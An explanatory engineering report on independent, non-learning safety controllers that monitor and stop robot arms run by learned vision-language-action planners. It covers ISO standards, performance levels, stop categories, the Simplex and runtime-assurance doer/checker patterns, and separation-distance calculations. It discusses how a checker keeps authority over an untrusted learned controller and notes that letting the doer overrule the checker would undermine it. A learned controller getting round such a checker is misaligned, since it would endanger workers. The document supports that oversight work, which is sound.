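# Independent safety controllers for robots with learned planners: how they work and what they assume about sensing, faults and stopping

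## Learned planners, safety functions and the standards behind them

A safety controller is a computer that monitors a robot and its surroundings, and slows or stops the robot when it breaks a set limit on speed, distance or force. Factories have used such controllers for decades with robots that repeat a fixed program. Robot makers now fit some robots with learned planners, trained models that choose the robot's movements, often directly from camera images and a written instruction. Nobody can list in advance every movement such a model will command. The safety controller does not learn and can stop the robot whatever the planner commands, so engineers can predict its behaviour even when they cannot predict the planner's.

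For example, a robot arm might move parts from a conveyor into a bin. The planner receives a camera image and outputs a fast movement towards the bin. At that moment a worker reaches into the bin to free a jammed part. The planner does not react, perhaps because its training data held few pictures of hands in bins or because the worker's glove is the same colour as the parts. A laser scanner beside the bin detects the worker and signals a second computer, which stops the arm.

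### From the planner to the motor

A movement command passes through three stages. The planner outputs a short series of target positions. A motion controller turns those targets into a smooth path and calculates where each joint should be, typically hundreds of times per second or more. A motor drive at each joint then sends current through the motor.

The safety controller is separate from this chain. It has its own inputs, such as the scanner, the emergency-stop button and position sensors on the joints, and its output goes to the drives and brakes, downstream of both the planner and the motion controller. It may let the motion controller brake the arm first, but it does not depend on this because it can cut power to the motors through safety functions built into the drives. Once the power is cut, the motors cannot carry out any commands the planner is still sending.

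Texas Instruments (2022), which makes chips for these systems, described the simplest layout, in which central processors handle computing and communication and two separate microcontrollers each handle one safety channel. Other layouts move one or both channels into the main processors, which saves chips but puts protection and ordinary control on the same silicon.

### What a learned planner is in late 2026

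The most common kind of learned planner is the vision-language-action model, a pretrained image-and-text model that engineers have trained further to output robot actions. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write its general form as π(A | o). The observation o consists of camera images, a language instruction and the robot's joint state. The output A is a "chunk" of the next H actions. For the arm at the bin, o would be the picture of the bin, the words "put the parts in the bin" and the current joint angles.

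Most recent models have 3 to 7 billion parameters, though a newer group stays under one billion and runs on consumer graphics cards. Some are a single network, while others couple a slow image-and-text model with a fast action module. In both designs, the large model runs only a few times per second but the robot needs commands tens of times per second, so the robot executes a chunk of several commands between runs. This affects safety because the robot can act on an image that no longer matches the scene. If a planner runs three times per second and moves the arm at one metre per second, the arm can travel 33 centimetres between runs.

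World-action models, the other main kind, predict future camera images as well as actions. A recent example is Runway's *Praxis-1*, an open-weight model from November 2026. The difference hardly matters for the safety controller, which has to handle any command from either kind.

### Why testing gives no worst case

A manufacturer would struggle to show that a learned planner is safe by testing alone. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some models with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene. Even a test record with no failures can leave a substantial failure probability possible. If a robot completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure probability is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives this bound as 13.9% after 20 trials and 5.8% after 50.

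*CORE-RL* (2026) uses such bounds to decide deployment, certifying a learned policy only if the upper bound on its failure probability is below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 5% and 90% confidence, 45 episodes without a failure are enough. This is a sensible way to decide whether a planner is good enough at its job, but it falls far short of the failure rates that machine safety engineers work with, which are at most around one dangerous failure in ten thousand hours.

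The same arithmetic applies to running time. To show with 95% confidence that dangerous failures occur less than once in a million hours, robots must run for about three million hours in total without one. That would take a single robot 342 years, but a thousand robots running day and night would need only about four months, so the time required does not by itself rule out such a test.

Nearly all such testing estimates a policy's mean score over a chosen distribution of environments, which is how *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) defines evaluation. A policy can have an excellent mean score and still fail every time in one rare scene, such as when a gloved hand is in the bin. *Physical AI* also points out that trials sharing a setup or an operator are not independent. Retraining produces a new model, to which the earlier test hours do not strictly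 apply. Testing can therefore support a claim about average behaviour in familiar conditions, but a limit on the worst command has to come from another source.

### Hazards and safety functions

A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a heavy arm moving where a hand might be. In a risk assessment, the designer lists a machine's hazards and estimates how severe and how likely the harm from each could be. Under ISO 12100, the general standard on machine risk, the designer first tries to remove the hazard, for instance with a lighter or slower arm, then adds safeguards, and only then relies on warnings and instructions.

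A safety function is one defined protective action carried out by the safeguards, and it needs a written specification before anyone builds it. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's accident insurers, sets out the required contents in *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023). For the arm at the bin, they would include the following, none of which depends on why the arm was moving: the trigger (the scanner detects a person within a set distance), the reaction (stop the arm), the safe state (the arm at standstill), the longest permitted response time, the behaviour if power fails, and the conditions for starting again.

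The designer also has to decide how reliable the function must be. In *Functional safety of machine controls*, Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues (2019) reduce this to three questions: whether the possible injury is irreversible, whether the worker is often in the danger zone (for example, more than once every fifteen minutes), and whether the worker can still get out of the way. The answers lead through a small decision tree, the risk graph, to a required performance level, which ranges from a if all three answers are favourable to e if all three are unfavourable. The answers involve judgement, and two competent designers may well give different ones.

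### Random and systematic failures

In this field, a failure is the event in which a part stops doing its job, and a fault is the state the part is in afterwards. When a relay contact welds shut, the relay has failed, and from then on it has a fault. Engineers count a failure as dangerous if it impairs the safety function. A broken cable that stops the arm unnecessarily is a nuisance, but it counts as a safe failure.

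Random hardware failures happen when parts break or wear out. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will fail, but a large number of relays fail at a fairly steady rate, which engineers can measure and use in calculations. They usually express it as the mean time to dangerous failure. For parts in a chain, the failure rates add.

A systematic failure has a cause that can be removed only by changing the design, manufacturing process, operating methods or documentation. If a programmer enters the wrong stopping distance, every copy of the controller has the error from the first day. Duplicating the hardware may not help. Hauke and colleagues describe two standard industrial controllers that back each other up but share a power supply, so a single overvoltage can disable both. Component data sheets don't give failure rates for such failures, so the standards address them through specifications,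 reviews, tests, diverse designs and protection against voltage changes.

A learned planner's bad commands are closest to systematic faults. Unless the model samples its outputs at random, the same weights given the same image produce the same movement in every robot, and no part has worn out. But the usual remedies for systematic faults fit poorly, because the error isn't in a line of code that a reviewer could find and correct. DGUV notes that the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 has no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence, a gap that ISO/IEC TR 5469 and TS 22440 address. The standard approach is to keep the planner outside the safety function and rate only the parts that stop the arm.

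### Performance levels and safety integrity levels

That grading uses either the performance levels (PL) of ISO 13849-1, which run from a to e, or the safety integrity levels (SIL) of IEC 61508, which run from 1 to 4. Both scales are based on PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failures of the safety function per hour. The last column below converts the highest rate in each band into an average time between dangerous failures, assuming continuous running.

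| PL | SIL | PFH | Average time between dangerous failures at the worst rate in the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | none | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 years |
| b | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| c | 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 years |
| d | 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| e | 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years |

SIL 4 is stricter still, and machinery does not use it.

The PFH covers the whole function from sensor to motor. If the scanner contributes 3 × 10⁻⁷, the safety controller 1 × 10⁻⁷ and the drives 2 × 10⁻⁷, the sum is 6 × 10⁻⁷, which lies in the band for PL d. A better controller would not move the function out of that band, because the scanner's contribution alone falls within it.

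A PFH measures how often protection is lost, not how often the planner misbehaves or someone is injured. An injury also requires a person to be in the way of a moving arm while the protection is down. A performance level requires a good PFH, but the designer must also show adequate measures against systematic failures. Hauke and colleagues warn that the best failure figures are of no benefit if the designer has overlooked something fundamental.

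### Categories, and why Category 3 matters

Reliable components alone are not enough to reach PL d. A channel is one complete path from sensor through logic to switch-off, and ISO 13849-1 caps its credited mean time to dangerous failure at 100 years, except in the strictest designs. A single untested channel at that cap has a dangerous failure rate of 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, just above the upper limit for PL d. To reach PL d, the designer must add tests or a second channel. The standard sorts these structures into five categories.

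Category B requires basic sound construction, and Category 1 adds well-tried components and principles. In both, a single fault can disable the safety function. Category 2 adds automatic tests of the channel. These tests must generally run at least a hundred times as often as the safety function is needed, or run whenever it is needed and fast enough to prevent harm. A fault that occurs between tests can still go undetected, and Category 2 reaches PL d at most.

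In Category 3, no single fault may cause the loss of the safety function. Designers nearly always achieve this with two channels. At the bin, the scanner would have two outputs, each connected to its own processor. Each processor would control its own switch in the motors' power supply, with the two switches in series. If one switch welds shut, the other still cuts the power. The processors also compare their results and check that both switches have opened, and they keep the arm from restarting if one has not. Running two copies of the software on one processor does not generally qualify, because one hardware fault can stop both copies.

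Category 3 requires the controller to detect a single fault only "whenever reasonably practicable", so some faults may stay hidden, and a second fault can then remove the protection. The test interval therefore matters. For relays that the system can test only by switching them, Hauke and colleagues give a minimum of one test per year at PL d and one per month at PL e. Category 4 is stricter. The controller must detect each single fault by the next time the safety function is needed or, where it cannot, the function must still work when undetected faults accumulate.

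### Three ways to stop

Stop categories are unrelated to the categories above. They come from IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, and Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarizes them. In stop category 0, the controller cuts power to the motors immediately. In stop category 1, the motors stay powered to bring the machine to a controlled stop, and then the controller cuts the power. Stop category 2 is a controlled stop with the power left on.

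After a category 0 stop, each joint brakes independently and as fast as it can, so the arm may swing off its programmed path, possibly towards something it would otherwise have missed. A category 1 stop normally keeps the arm on its path, but it depends on the drives working while the arm slows. ABB's *Product manual* for its IRC5 robot controller describes a common compromise, in which the servos brake the arm and the controller removes power after about one second.

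A category 2 stop suits a robot that stops often and should resume quickly. The motors stay powered, so a stray command could move the arm, and a safety function has to monitor the standstill and cut the power if a joint moves. A category 0 stop relies on the machine staying put without power. A pedestal-mounted arm with brakes does, but a legged robot may fall over, which is the problem ISO 25785-1 is meant to address.

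### What the standards cover

IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety systems built from electrical, electronic and programmable parts, in any industry. IEC 62061 applies its approach to machinery and keeps its scale of safety integrity levels (SIL). ISO 13849-1 also covers machinery but extends to hydraulic, pneumatic and mechanical parts, and uses performance levels instead. Hauke and colleagues report that 90% of the 715 people surveyed in 2012 and 2013 used ISO 13849-1. That standard does not specify which safety functions a particular machine needs or how reliable each must be (ISO, 2023, Scope). ISO 10218 specifies these for robots. Part 1 covers the robot as an incomplete machine, and Part 2 covers the finished application, including the gripper, the workpieces and the task program. Where ISO 10218 differs from the more general standards, it takes precedence.

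ISO published new editions of both parts in February 2025. The previous editions set a single requirement for safety functions, which was PL d with Category 3, or SIL 2 with tolerance of one hardware fault. Matthias Umbreit, who sits on ISO's robotics committee, writes in IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* that the new edition largely replaces this with a default level for each function. The default for an emergency stop is now PL c. The default is PL d for a protective stop, the kind the scanner at the bin triggers, and for the function that holds the arm to a reduced speed of at most 250 millimetres per second. A designer may depart from a default after a fuller risk assessment. The risk graph can also give a different level from the default. If a worker reaches in every ten minutes, next to an arm strong enough to maim and too fast to dodge, all three of the graph's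 questions have the worst answer and the result is PL e, one level above the PL d default.

In Part 1, ISO (2025) also divides robots into two classes. Class I is for robots too weak to pose a significant hazard, usually with PL b, and Class II is for all others. Both parts add cybersecurity requirements. On 7 September 2026 the European Commission listed both as harmonised standards, so a manufacturer who follows them is presumed to conform to the EU Machinery Directive requirements they cover.

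The new edition also incorporates most of ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people. Most of that content is in Part 2, including speed and separation monitoring, which keeps the robot far enough from people to stop before contact, and power and force limiting, which allows contact below set thresholds. The new edition no longer uses the term "collaborative robot". According to Part 2 (ISO, 2025), a designer can validate only an application as collaborative, since the same arm may carry a box of tissues or a hot metal bolt. This is hard to reconcile with learned planners, which are promoted for letting users give a robot a new task with a new sentence.

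Both parts of ISO 10218 apply to industrial workplaces where the people near the robot are working adults. They exclude consumer products and service robots in places open to the public, so they don't cover the same arm and planner installed in a family kitchen. Part 2 also excludes hazards that arise from mobility when an arm is mounted on a mobile platform.

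## The case for a separate, non-learning safety controller

Engineers who favour a separate safety controller argue that nobody has to prove a learned planner correct as long as a controller small enough to analyse fully can override it. The best-known version of this idea is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*.

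### Sha's Simplex architecture

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose a programmer has formally verified a slow sorting method but cannot verify a much faster one. The programmer can still use the fast sorter by placing a small verified program between it and the list. This program lets the fast sorter reorder the items but not add, delete or change any. Once the fast sorter finishes, the verified program checks that the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast sorter takes too long, the slow method sorts the list instead. The user always gets a correctly sorted list, whatever is wrong with the fast sorter, and Sha notes that the proof would hold even if the fast sorter were a human.

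Checking a robot's command is harder because a simple controller cannot judge whether swinging the arm left makes sense for the task. Sha's solution is to check the state the machine would be in after carrying out the command. If the simple controller could still keep the machine stable from that state, the system gives the command "the benefit of doubt" and accepts it. Otherwise, the system rejects it.

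*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses the usual names for the three parts of the design. A high-performance controller performs the task and needs no guarantees. A high-assurance controller keeps the system safe, possibly with lower performance. A decision module monitors the state and the proposed actions, and switches between the two controllers. In a robot with a learned planner, the planner is part of the high-performance controller.

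The decision module can work without understanding the planner. In a simple case, an arm moves towards a wall at speed v, and the high-assurance controller can only brake, at a deceleration a. The arm needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, which is 10 centimetres at 1 m/s and 5 m/s². The decision module has to act before the wall is that close, because the planner might speed the arm up before the next check. If checks run every 10 milliseconds and the motors can accelerate the arm at 5 m/s², the arm could travel another centimetre and reach 1.05 m/s, from which it needs 11 centimetres to stop. So the decision module must take over when the wall is about 12 centimetres away. This calculation uses the strength of the motors and brakes but nothing about how the planner chooses its commands.

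The set of states from which the high-assurance controller can recover is hard to calculate for a robot with many joints. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies this difficulty as the main constraint on the switching rule. If engineers overestimate the set, the switch comes too late, and if they underestimate it, the high-assurance controller takes over when the planner was doing nothing dangerous.

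Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle. The fallback for an industrial robot is usually just to brake, which is much cruder. This is acceptable in principle because, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out, Simplex does not require the two controllers to do the same job. Braking is also far easier to verify than a set of flight laws, but it stops the robot's work, whereas the 777 can keep flying on its secondary controller.

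According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed Simplex for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems and updating controllers while a system was running. Simplex suits learned planners, which developers retrain often, because the 12-centimetre calculation stays the same for every new version.

### Runtime assurance and the doer/checker pattern

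Aviation engineers call the same approach runtime assurance. The standards body ASTM published a standard for it, F3269, in October 2017. NASA traces the standard to its own research on an architecture in which several monitors watch an untrusted system. NASA researchers also worked on rules for resolving conflicts between goals, such as when protecting human life should come before protecting the aircraft.

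The first edition of ASTM F3269 covered unmanned aircraft. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), covers aircraft systems in general. It presents runtime assurance "as an alternative to design-time assurance" for complex functions. Design-time assurance means showing, before the aircraft flies, that developers built the software under a process strict enough for the harm it could cause. A trained network fits that process badly because nobody wrote its behaviour down as requirements. F3269 instead applies the strict process to the monitors and the fallback. AI Standards Hub, a catalogue of standards, quotes the rule that these components must meet the assurance level set by the safety assessment.

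Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) applies the idea to learned components. The company accepts that such a component "may still contain surprises" and relies on the surrounding architecture to keep them from affecting safety. The approach also has support beyond manufacturers. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who explained the reasoning behind the revised standard, include an author from the US Federal Aviation Administration, though this does not mean that the agency has approved any particular system.

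Philip Koopman, who teaches system safety at Carnegie Mellon University, calls this design doer/checker, because the doer chooses actions and the checker decides whether the machine may carry them out. The design mainly serves to keep high-integrity parts separate from low-integrity ones. If the checker alone can guarantee safety, the doer's developers can work to ordinary software standards. Koopman (2025), in *Safety Architecture & Redundancy Patterns*, distinguishes this from redundancy that detects a fault and shuts the system down, and from redundancy that keeps the system running after a fault.

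The checker has to be simple enough to verify, so it will block some safe actions. If designers respond by letting the doer overrule it, for instance by reporting that a gap is wide enough, an unverified component will again be making the safety decision. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, the learned controller should supply the capability but have authority over the machine only while the runtime check allows it.

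### How an industrial safety controller works

In a factory robot, the safety controller is a set of hardware and software parts that engineers can analyse one at a time. It first has to determine the arm's position. Many arms have two position sensors on each joint, often one on each side of the gearbox, and the controller compares their readings.

ABB's *Functional safety and SafeMove* (2025) describes an alternative that needs only one sensor per joint. The safety controller compares the measured motor position with the position the main computer commanded. The motor always lags slightly, but a larger gap means the drive is not working properly, and the controller stops the arm. The sensor's output can also be checked, because it consists of the sine and cosine of the motor's angle, and their squares must add up to 1.

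This comparison cannot detect a bad command from a planner. If the planner commands the arm to move into a worker's hand and the motor carries out the command, the commanded and measured positions match. ABB therefore has a second kind of supervision, which compares the arm's position and speed with limits that an authorised person has set. Two processors do these calculations in parallel.

A processor might also freeze, so designers add a watchdog, a timer that the processor must reset at regular intervals. If the processor hangs, the timer runs out and separate hardware cuts power to the motors. Some watchdogs also react to a reset that comes too early, because a program stuck in a short loop might otherwise keep resetting the timer.

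The safety controller has to exchange messages with the scanner and the drives, often over the same network that carries the planner's commands. Because certifying every cable and switch in that network would be expensive, engineers treat it as a "black channel", meaning they assume nothing about its reliability and put all the protection into the devices at each end.

FailSafe over EtherCAT is one protocol that works this way. The sender adds a connection number and a checksum to the safety data, and calculates the checksum using a counter that changes with each message. This lets the receiver detect messages that are corrupted, repeated or meant for another device. Both ends also run a watchdog, so if a message is late or missing, the receiver goes to its safe state. A planner that flooded the network with data could therefore cause an unnecessary stop, but it could not keep the arm moving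 by delaying the stop signal. Some corrupted messages could still pass the checks by chance. Protocol designers usually limit the rate of such errors to 1% of the permitted failure rate. For SIL 3, that limit is 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The manual for the UR10 arm (Universal Robots, 2015) specifies directly wired safety inputs that allow movement only while they carry 24 volts. If someone cuts the cable, the voltage drops and the arm stops.

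IEC 61800-5-2 defines the standard safety functions of the motor drives, the last part of the chain. Safe Torque Off gives a category 0 stop by blocking the signals that switch current through the motor, so the motor cannot produce torque. Safe Stop 1 gives a category 1 stop by braking the motor before applying Safe Torque Off. Safely-Limited Speed lets the motor run but reacts if it exceeds a set speed. A motor without torque can't hold up a raised arm, so the drive must also close a mechanical brake.

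The choice of reaction affects the response time. *Response time when reporting the limit violation via safe communication*, from the drive maker SEW-Eurodrive, gives the time for Safely-Limited Speed with Safe Torque Off as the speed measurement time plus two processing cycles. For a timed Safe Stop 1, the designer adds the set braking delay and the time the brake takes to close. SEW-Eurodrive then multiplies the total by 1.002 as a small correction.

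### From a broken limit to standstill

The UR10 manual gives an unusually complete account of the timing. Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ* lists that generation of arms as having reached end of life in 2022, but the sequence is still typical. The table below shows the latest time at which each step may happen when the tool exceeds its speed limit, which leads to a category 0 stop, and when someone presses the emergency stop, which leads to a category 1 stop.

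| Latest time | Tool exceeds its speed limit | Someone presses the emergency stop |
|---|---|---|
| 24 ms | | The joints start to brake |
| 250 ms | The safety system detects the violation and starts to remove power | |
| 524 ms | | All joints are at rest |
| 1,124 ms | | Motor power is off |
| 1,250 ms | The arm has stopped and its 48-volt supply is below 7.3 volts | |

During a category 1 stop, the ordinary motion controller does the braking and the safety system monitors it. The safety system compares each joint's speed with a ramp that falls from the maximum joint speed to zero in 500 milliseconds. If a joint goes faster than the ramp allows, the safety system switches to a category 0 stop, so stopping safely does not depend on the motion controller working correctly.

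The emergency stop also has a worst case of 1,250 milliseconds. This figure assumes that the monitoring of every joint fails at once and that the system removes power only after 524 milliseconds, with the arm still at maximum speed (Universal Robots, 2018). The realistic maximum is about 400 milliseconds for the UR10 and 300 for the smaller UR3. A tool that kept moving at 1 m/s for the whole 1,250 milliseconds would travel 1.25 metres, while one that braked evenly from that speed and stopped after 400 milliseconds would travel about 21 centimetres. Universal Robots rates the longer time at PL d, Category 3, and the shorter at PL d but only Category 2, so a designer who needs tolerance of any single fault has to plan for the longer one.

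In newer controllers, the electronics account for little of this time. ABB states that its controller orders a stop within 4 milliseconds when the arm exceeds one of its own limits. An external stop signal takes up to 24 milliseconds to process over direct wiring, or 10 milliseconds plus the network's cycle time over a safety network. Nearly all the remaining time is spent slowing a heavy arm, so making the arm lighter or slower would shorten the stop much more than using a faster safety computer.

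### The safety functions of one robot arm

Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table* lists 23 safety functions for the company's UR20 arm. The table's tolerances matter when setting limits. For example, a designer who has to keep the tool below 250 millimetres per second should allow for the tool speed tolerance of 50 millimetres per second.

| No. | Safety function | What happens | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
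| 1 | Emergency stop | Arm brakes, then loses motor power | |
| 2 | Safeguard stop, for scanners and light curtains | Arm brakes and holds still with power on | |
| 3 | Joint position limit | Arm slows or stops before the limit | |
| 4 | Joint speed limit | Arm slows or stops | 1.15° per second |
| 5 | Tool position and orientation limit | Arm slows or stops before the limit | 40 mm, 3° |
| 6 | Tool and elbow speed limit | Arm stops | 50 mm per second |
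| 7 | Tool and elbow force limit | Joints limit their torque, or arm stops | 25 N |
| 8 | Momentum limit | Arm stops | 3 kg m/s |
| 9 | Power limit | Arm limits motor current | 10 W |
| 10–14 | Status outputs | Other machines learn whether the arm is moving, stopping or using its reduced limits | |
| 15 | Stopping time limit | Arm slows or stops | 50 ms |
| 16 | Stopping distance limit | Arm slows or stops | 40 mm |
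| 17 | Safe home position | An output confirms that the arm is in its home position | 1.7° |
| 18–20 | Hand-held enabling switch | In manual mode, arm moves only while the switch is half-pressed | |
| 21 | Wrist clamping torque limit | Arm stops | |
| 22–23 | Safety planes linked to outputs and inputs | Arm signals that it has crossed a plane, or an outside signal activates the plane | 40 mm |

All 23 functions are rated PL d with Category 3, and each has a PFH below 1.8 × 10⁻⁷, which is less than one dangerous failure in 630 years of continuous running. This figure doesn't include the failure rate of a scanner or other external device, which the designer adds.

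Other manufacturers offer a similar set of safety functions. Franka Robotics' *Hardware Manual Franka Research 3* (2026), for an arm widely used in research on learned planners, gives a PFH of 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ for nearly all its safety functions. That figure alone would fit the band for PL e, but Franka rates these functions PL d. The one exception, the function that switches off power to the tool, reaches only PL b.

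### What the argument assumes

The case for a separate safety controller depends on five premises. If all five are true, the planner can cause a serious injury only in the rare event that the safety function fails.

1. The limits are right, so a robot that stays within them does not seriously injure anyone.
2. The measurements are right, so the safety controller knows when the robot breaks a limit.
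3. The override always works, and works in time.
4. The planner and the safety controller do not fail together.
5. The stopped robot is safe.

Sha names three properties that designers must verify, mostly about the override and its independence: faults in the complex software must not corrupt the simple component, the simple component must run on time, and it must work correctly despite every fault the designers have considered. Engineers can support these claims with proofs, tests and failure rates. The other premises also depend on the workplace, so certifying the controller is not enough to establish them.

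How well the limits protect people depends on the risk assessment behind them. ABB warns against relying on a configuration for personal safety until it has been validated on the actual robot. The limits also cover the arm better than its tool. According to Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces*, the safety system does not protect or monitor the gripper or other device at the end of the arm.

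Some measurement errors matter more with a learned planner. ABB's comparison of commanded and measured positions needs the correct weight of whatever the arm is carrying. An optional function can confirm that weight, but only by choosing from a list entered in advance. After picking up an object, the arm must leave a marked zone in a straight line at a set speed while the controller compares the joint torques with its model. If the controller cannot confirm the weight, the arm stops and a person has to repeat the procedure in manual mode. This works for a robot that handles a few known parts, but not for a planner that picks unfamiliar objects out of a bin.

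The evidence for the override is the strongest of the five. The PFH figures come from decades of experience with similar components, and outside bodies such as TÜV Rheinland have certified the designs. But the override cannot stop an arm instantly. ABB says its arms start braking only after they cross the boundary of a forbidden zone, so the designer has to leave extra space beyond that boundary.

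Independence is harder to judge from a data sheet. In ABB's design, the safety controller receives both the ordered and the measured positions through the main computer, although as separate processes. The controller is therefore only partly separate, and a chip that carries both the safety processors and ordinary control software provides even less separation. This doesn't make ABB's design unsafe, and an outside institute has assessed it.

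Stopping is usually safe for an arm bolted to a pedestal, but not always. When Franka's arm loses power, it sinks a few centimetres as its joints lock. Universal Robots warns that a gripper may drop its load if it loses power. A stopped arm can also trap someone against a table, which is why Franka supplies a tool for unlocking the joints by hand. For a robot that has to balance on two legs, stopping may not be safe at all.

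### Unnecessary stops and loosened limits

The main objection to a separate safety controller is that it can make the robot unproductive. A learned planner may often break the controller's limits unless someone has built them into its training or software. Recovery can be slow. After an ABB arm enters a forbidden zone, a person has to switch it to manual mode and steer it back out. If this takes two minutes and happens after every ten minutes of work, the robot loses 17% of its working time. Those losses might lead a manager to ask for wider limits, which would weaken the protection even though its performance level stays the same.

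Defenders of the approach reply that a well-designed robot rarely reaches its limits, because ordinary motion software can read them and slow the arm in advance. This software needs no safety rating, since the safety controller still stops the arm if the software fails to keep it within the limits. Universal Robots' arms slow down before they reach a position limit, and ABB's SafeMove Assistant plans movements at 96% of the permitted speed by default.

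Designers can also reserve strict limits for the situations that need them. Universal Robots' arms have two sets of limits, normal and reduced, and a scanner can switch the arm to the reduced set when someone comes near. After a safeguard stop, the arm can resume by itself once the person has left. If such stops take up five seconds of every ten minutes, the arm loses less than 1% of its working time.

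Loosening the limits also takes some effort. On ABB's controller, only authorised users can change the safety settings, and any change alters a checksum that the safety technician compares with the signed report. Under Universal Robots' UR10 manual, an owner who changes any safety parameter must treat the robot as a new system and do a new risk assessment. These measures make changes visible and inconvenient, but they can't prevent an authorised person from approving a bad one.

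The reply is convincing for robots that run fixed programs, since an engineer can adjust the program until it no longer triggers stops. It is weaker for learned planners, which developers often connect through interfaces that let an outside computer steer the arm. ABB warns that its Assistant doesn't account for path corrections made at a lower level, and that this raises the risk of violations with one such interface, Externally Guided Motion. Developers who use these interfaces would have to add other software to adjust the planner's commands before they reach a limit, or accept more stops.

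## How speed, distance and force limits are calculated

A safety controller uses numerical limits, such as a minimum distance to the nearest person or a maximum speed for the arm. Engineers calculate these limits differently depending on whether the robot may touch anyone. They work with distances and times for speed and separation monitoring, which rules out contact. Power and force limiting allows contact, so engineers calculate the arm's maximum speed from the force a body can tolerate.

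Both calculations need inputs such as how quickly the sensors detect a person and how much weight the arm is carrying. Some of these inputs are harder to know when a learned planner plans the robot's motion.

Both methods come from ISO/TS 15066. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 puts the distance formulas in an annex that designers must follow. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) notes that the same edition adopted the contact limits unchanged.

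### The protective separation distance

The protective separation distance is the shortest permitted distance between a person and any dangerous moving part of the robot. It has to cover everything that could close the gap before the arm is at rest. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) gives the formula from ISO/TS 15066, which adds up six contributions:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h is the distance the person travels towards the robot. People keep walking while the system reacts and while the arm brakes, so S_h is their speed multiplied by the sum of the two times.
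- S_r is the distance the robot travels during the reaction time, before it starts to brake.
- S_s is the robot's stopping distance.
- C is a fixed allowance for intrusion, meaning how far a hand or arm can get into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.
- Z_d is the possible error in the measured position of the person.
- Z_r is the possible error in the measured position of the robot.

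Designers who do not measure a person's speed usually assume 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk. ISO 13855, the standard on where to place safeguards, also gives 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand or arm. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) uses both values and calculates the intrusion allowance for a light curtain as C = 8(d − 14), where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. If d is 30, the allowance is 128 millimetres.

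The formula becomes easier to use if the robot keeps a constant speed v_r during the reaction time T_r and then brakes at a constant rate a. With v_h as the person's speed, *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) writes it as:

S = v_h (T_r + v_r/a) + v_r T_r + v_r²/(2a) + C

In this version, C also has to cover the position errors.

In this worked example, a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards an arm that is moving towards them at 1.0 m/s. The reaction time is 0.15 seconds, the arm brakes at 2.5 m/s², and C is 0.25 metres. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) used all of these values except the arm's speed when they tested a UR10e arm in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*. The arm takes 0.4 seconds to brake. The table also shows the result for a reaction time of 0.35 seconds.

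| Contribution | Reaction time 0.15 s | Reaction time 0.35 s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 0.88 m | 1.20 m |
| Robot's travel before braking | 0.15 m | 0.35 m |
| Robot's stopping distance | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Intrusion allowance | 0.25 m | 0.25 m |
| Total | 1.48 m | 2.00 m |

The person's walking accounts for more than half of the total in both cases, so slow perception increases it substantially. Each extra tenth of a second of delay adds 26 centimetres, 16 from the person's movement and 10 from the robot's. A designer who replaces a fast laser scanner with a slower camera system has to provide that extra space on the factory floor or slow the arm down.

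Solving the formula for v_r gives the highest speed the arm may have at a given distance:

v_r = √(v_h² + (a T_r)² + 2a(S − C)) − a T_r − v_h

With the shorter reaction time, the arm in the example may move at up to 1.0 m/s when the person is 1.48 metres away and up to 0.56 m/s at 1 metre. It must have stopped by the time the person is 0.49 metres away. With the longer reaction time, it may move at only 0.60 m/s at 1.48 metres and must have stopped by 0.81 metres.

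The rule is cautious because it assumes the person walks straight at the robot without slowing down. Predictive versions, which also use the person's measured acceleration, can let the arm keep working at shorter distances. The rule also depends on accurate inputs. The stopping time and the stopping distance, for instance, have to describe the same stop. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates a distance of only 0.236 metres, before the intrusion allowance and the error in the person's position, for an arm that moves at 5 m/s, reacts in 4 milliseconds and stops in 100 milliseconds over 50 millimetres. But an arm that brakes evenly from 5 m/s in 100 milliseconds travels 250 millimetres, which would raise the result to about 0.44 metres.

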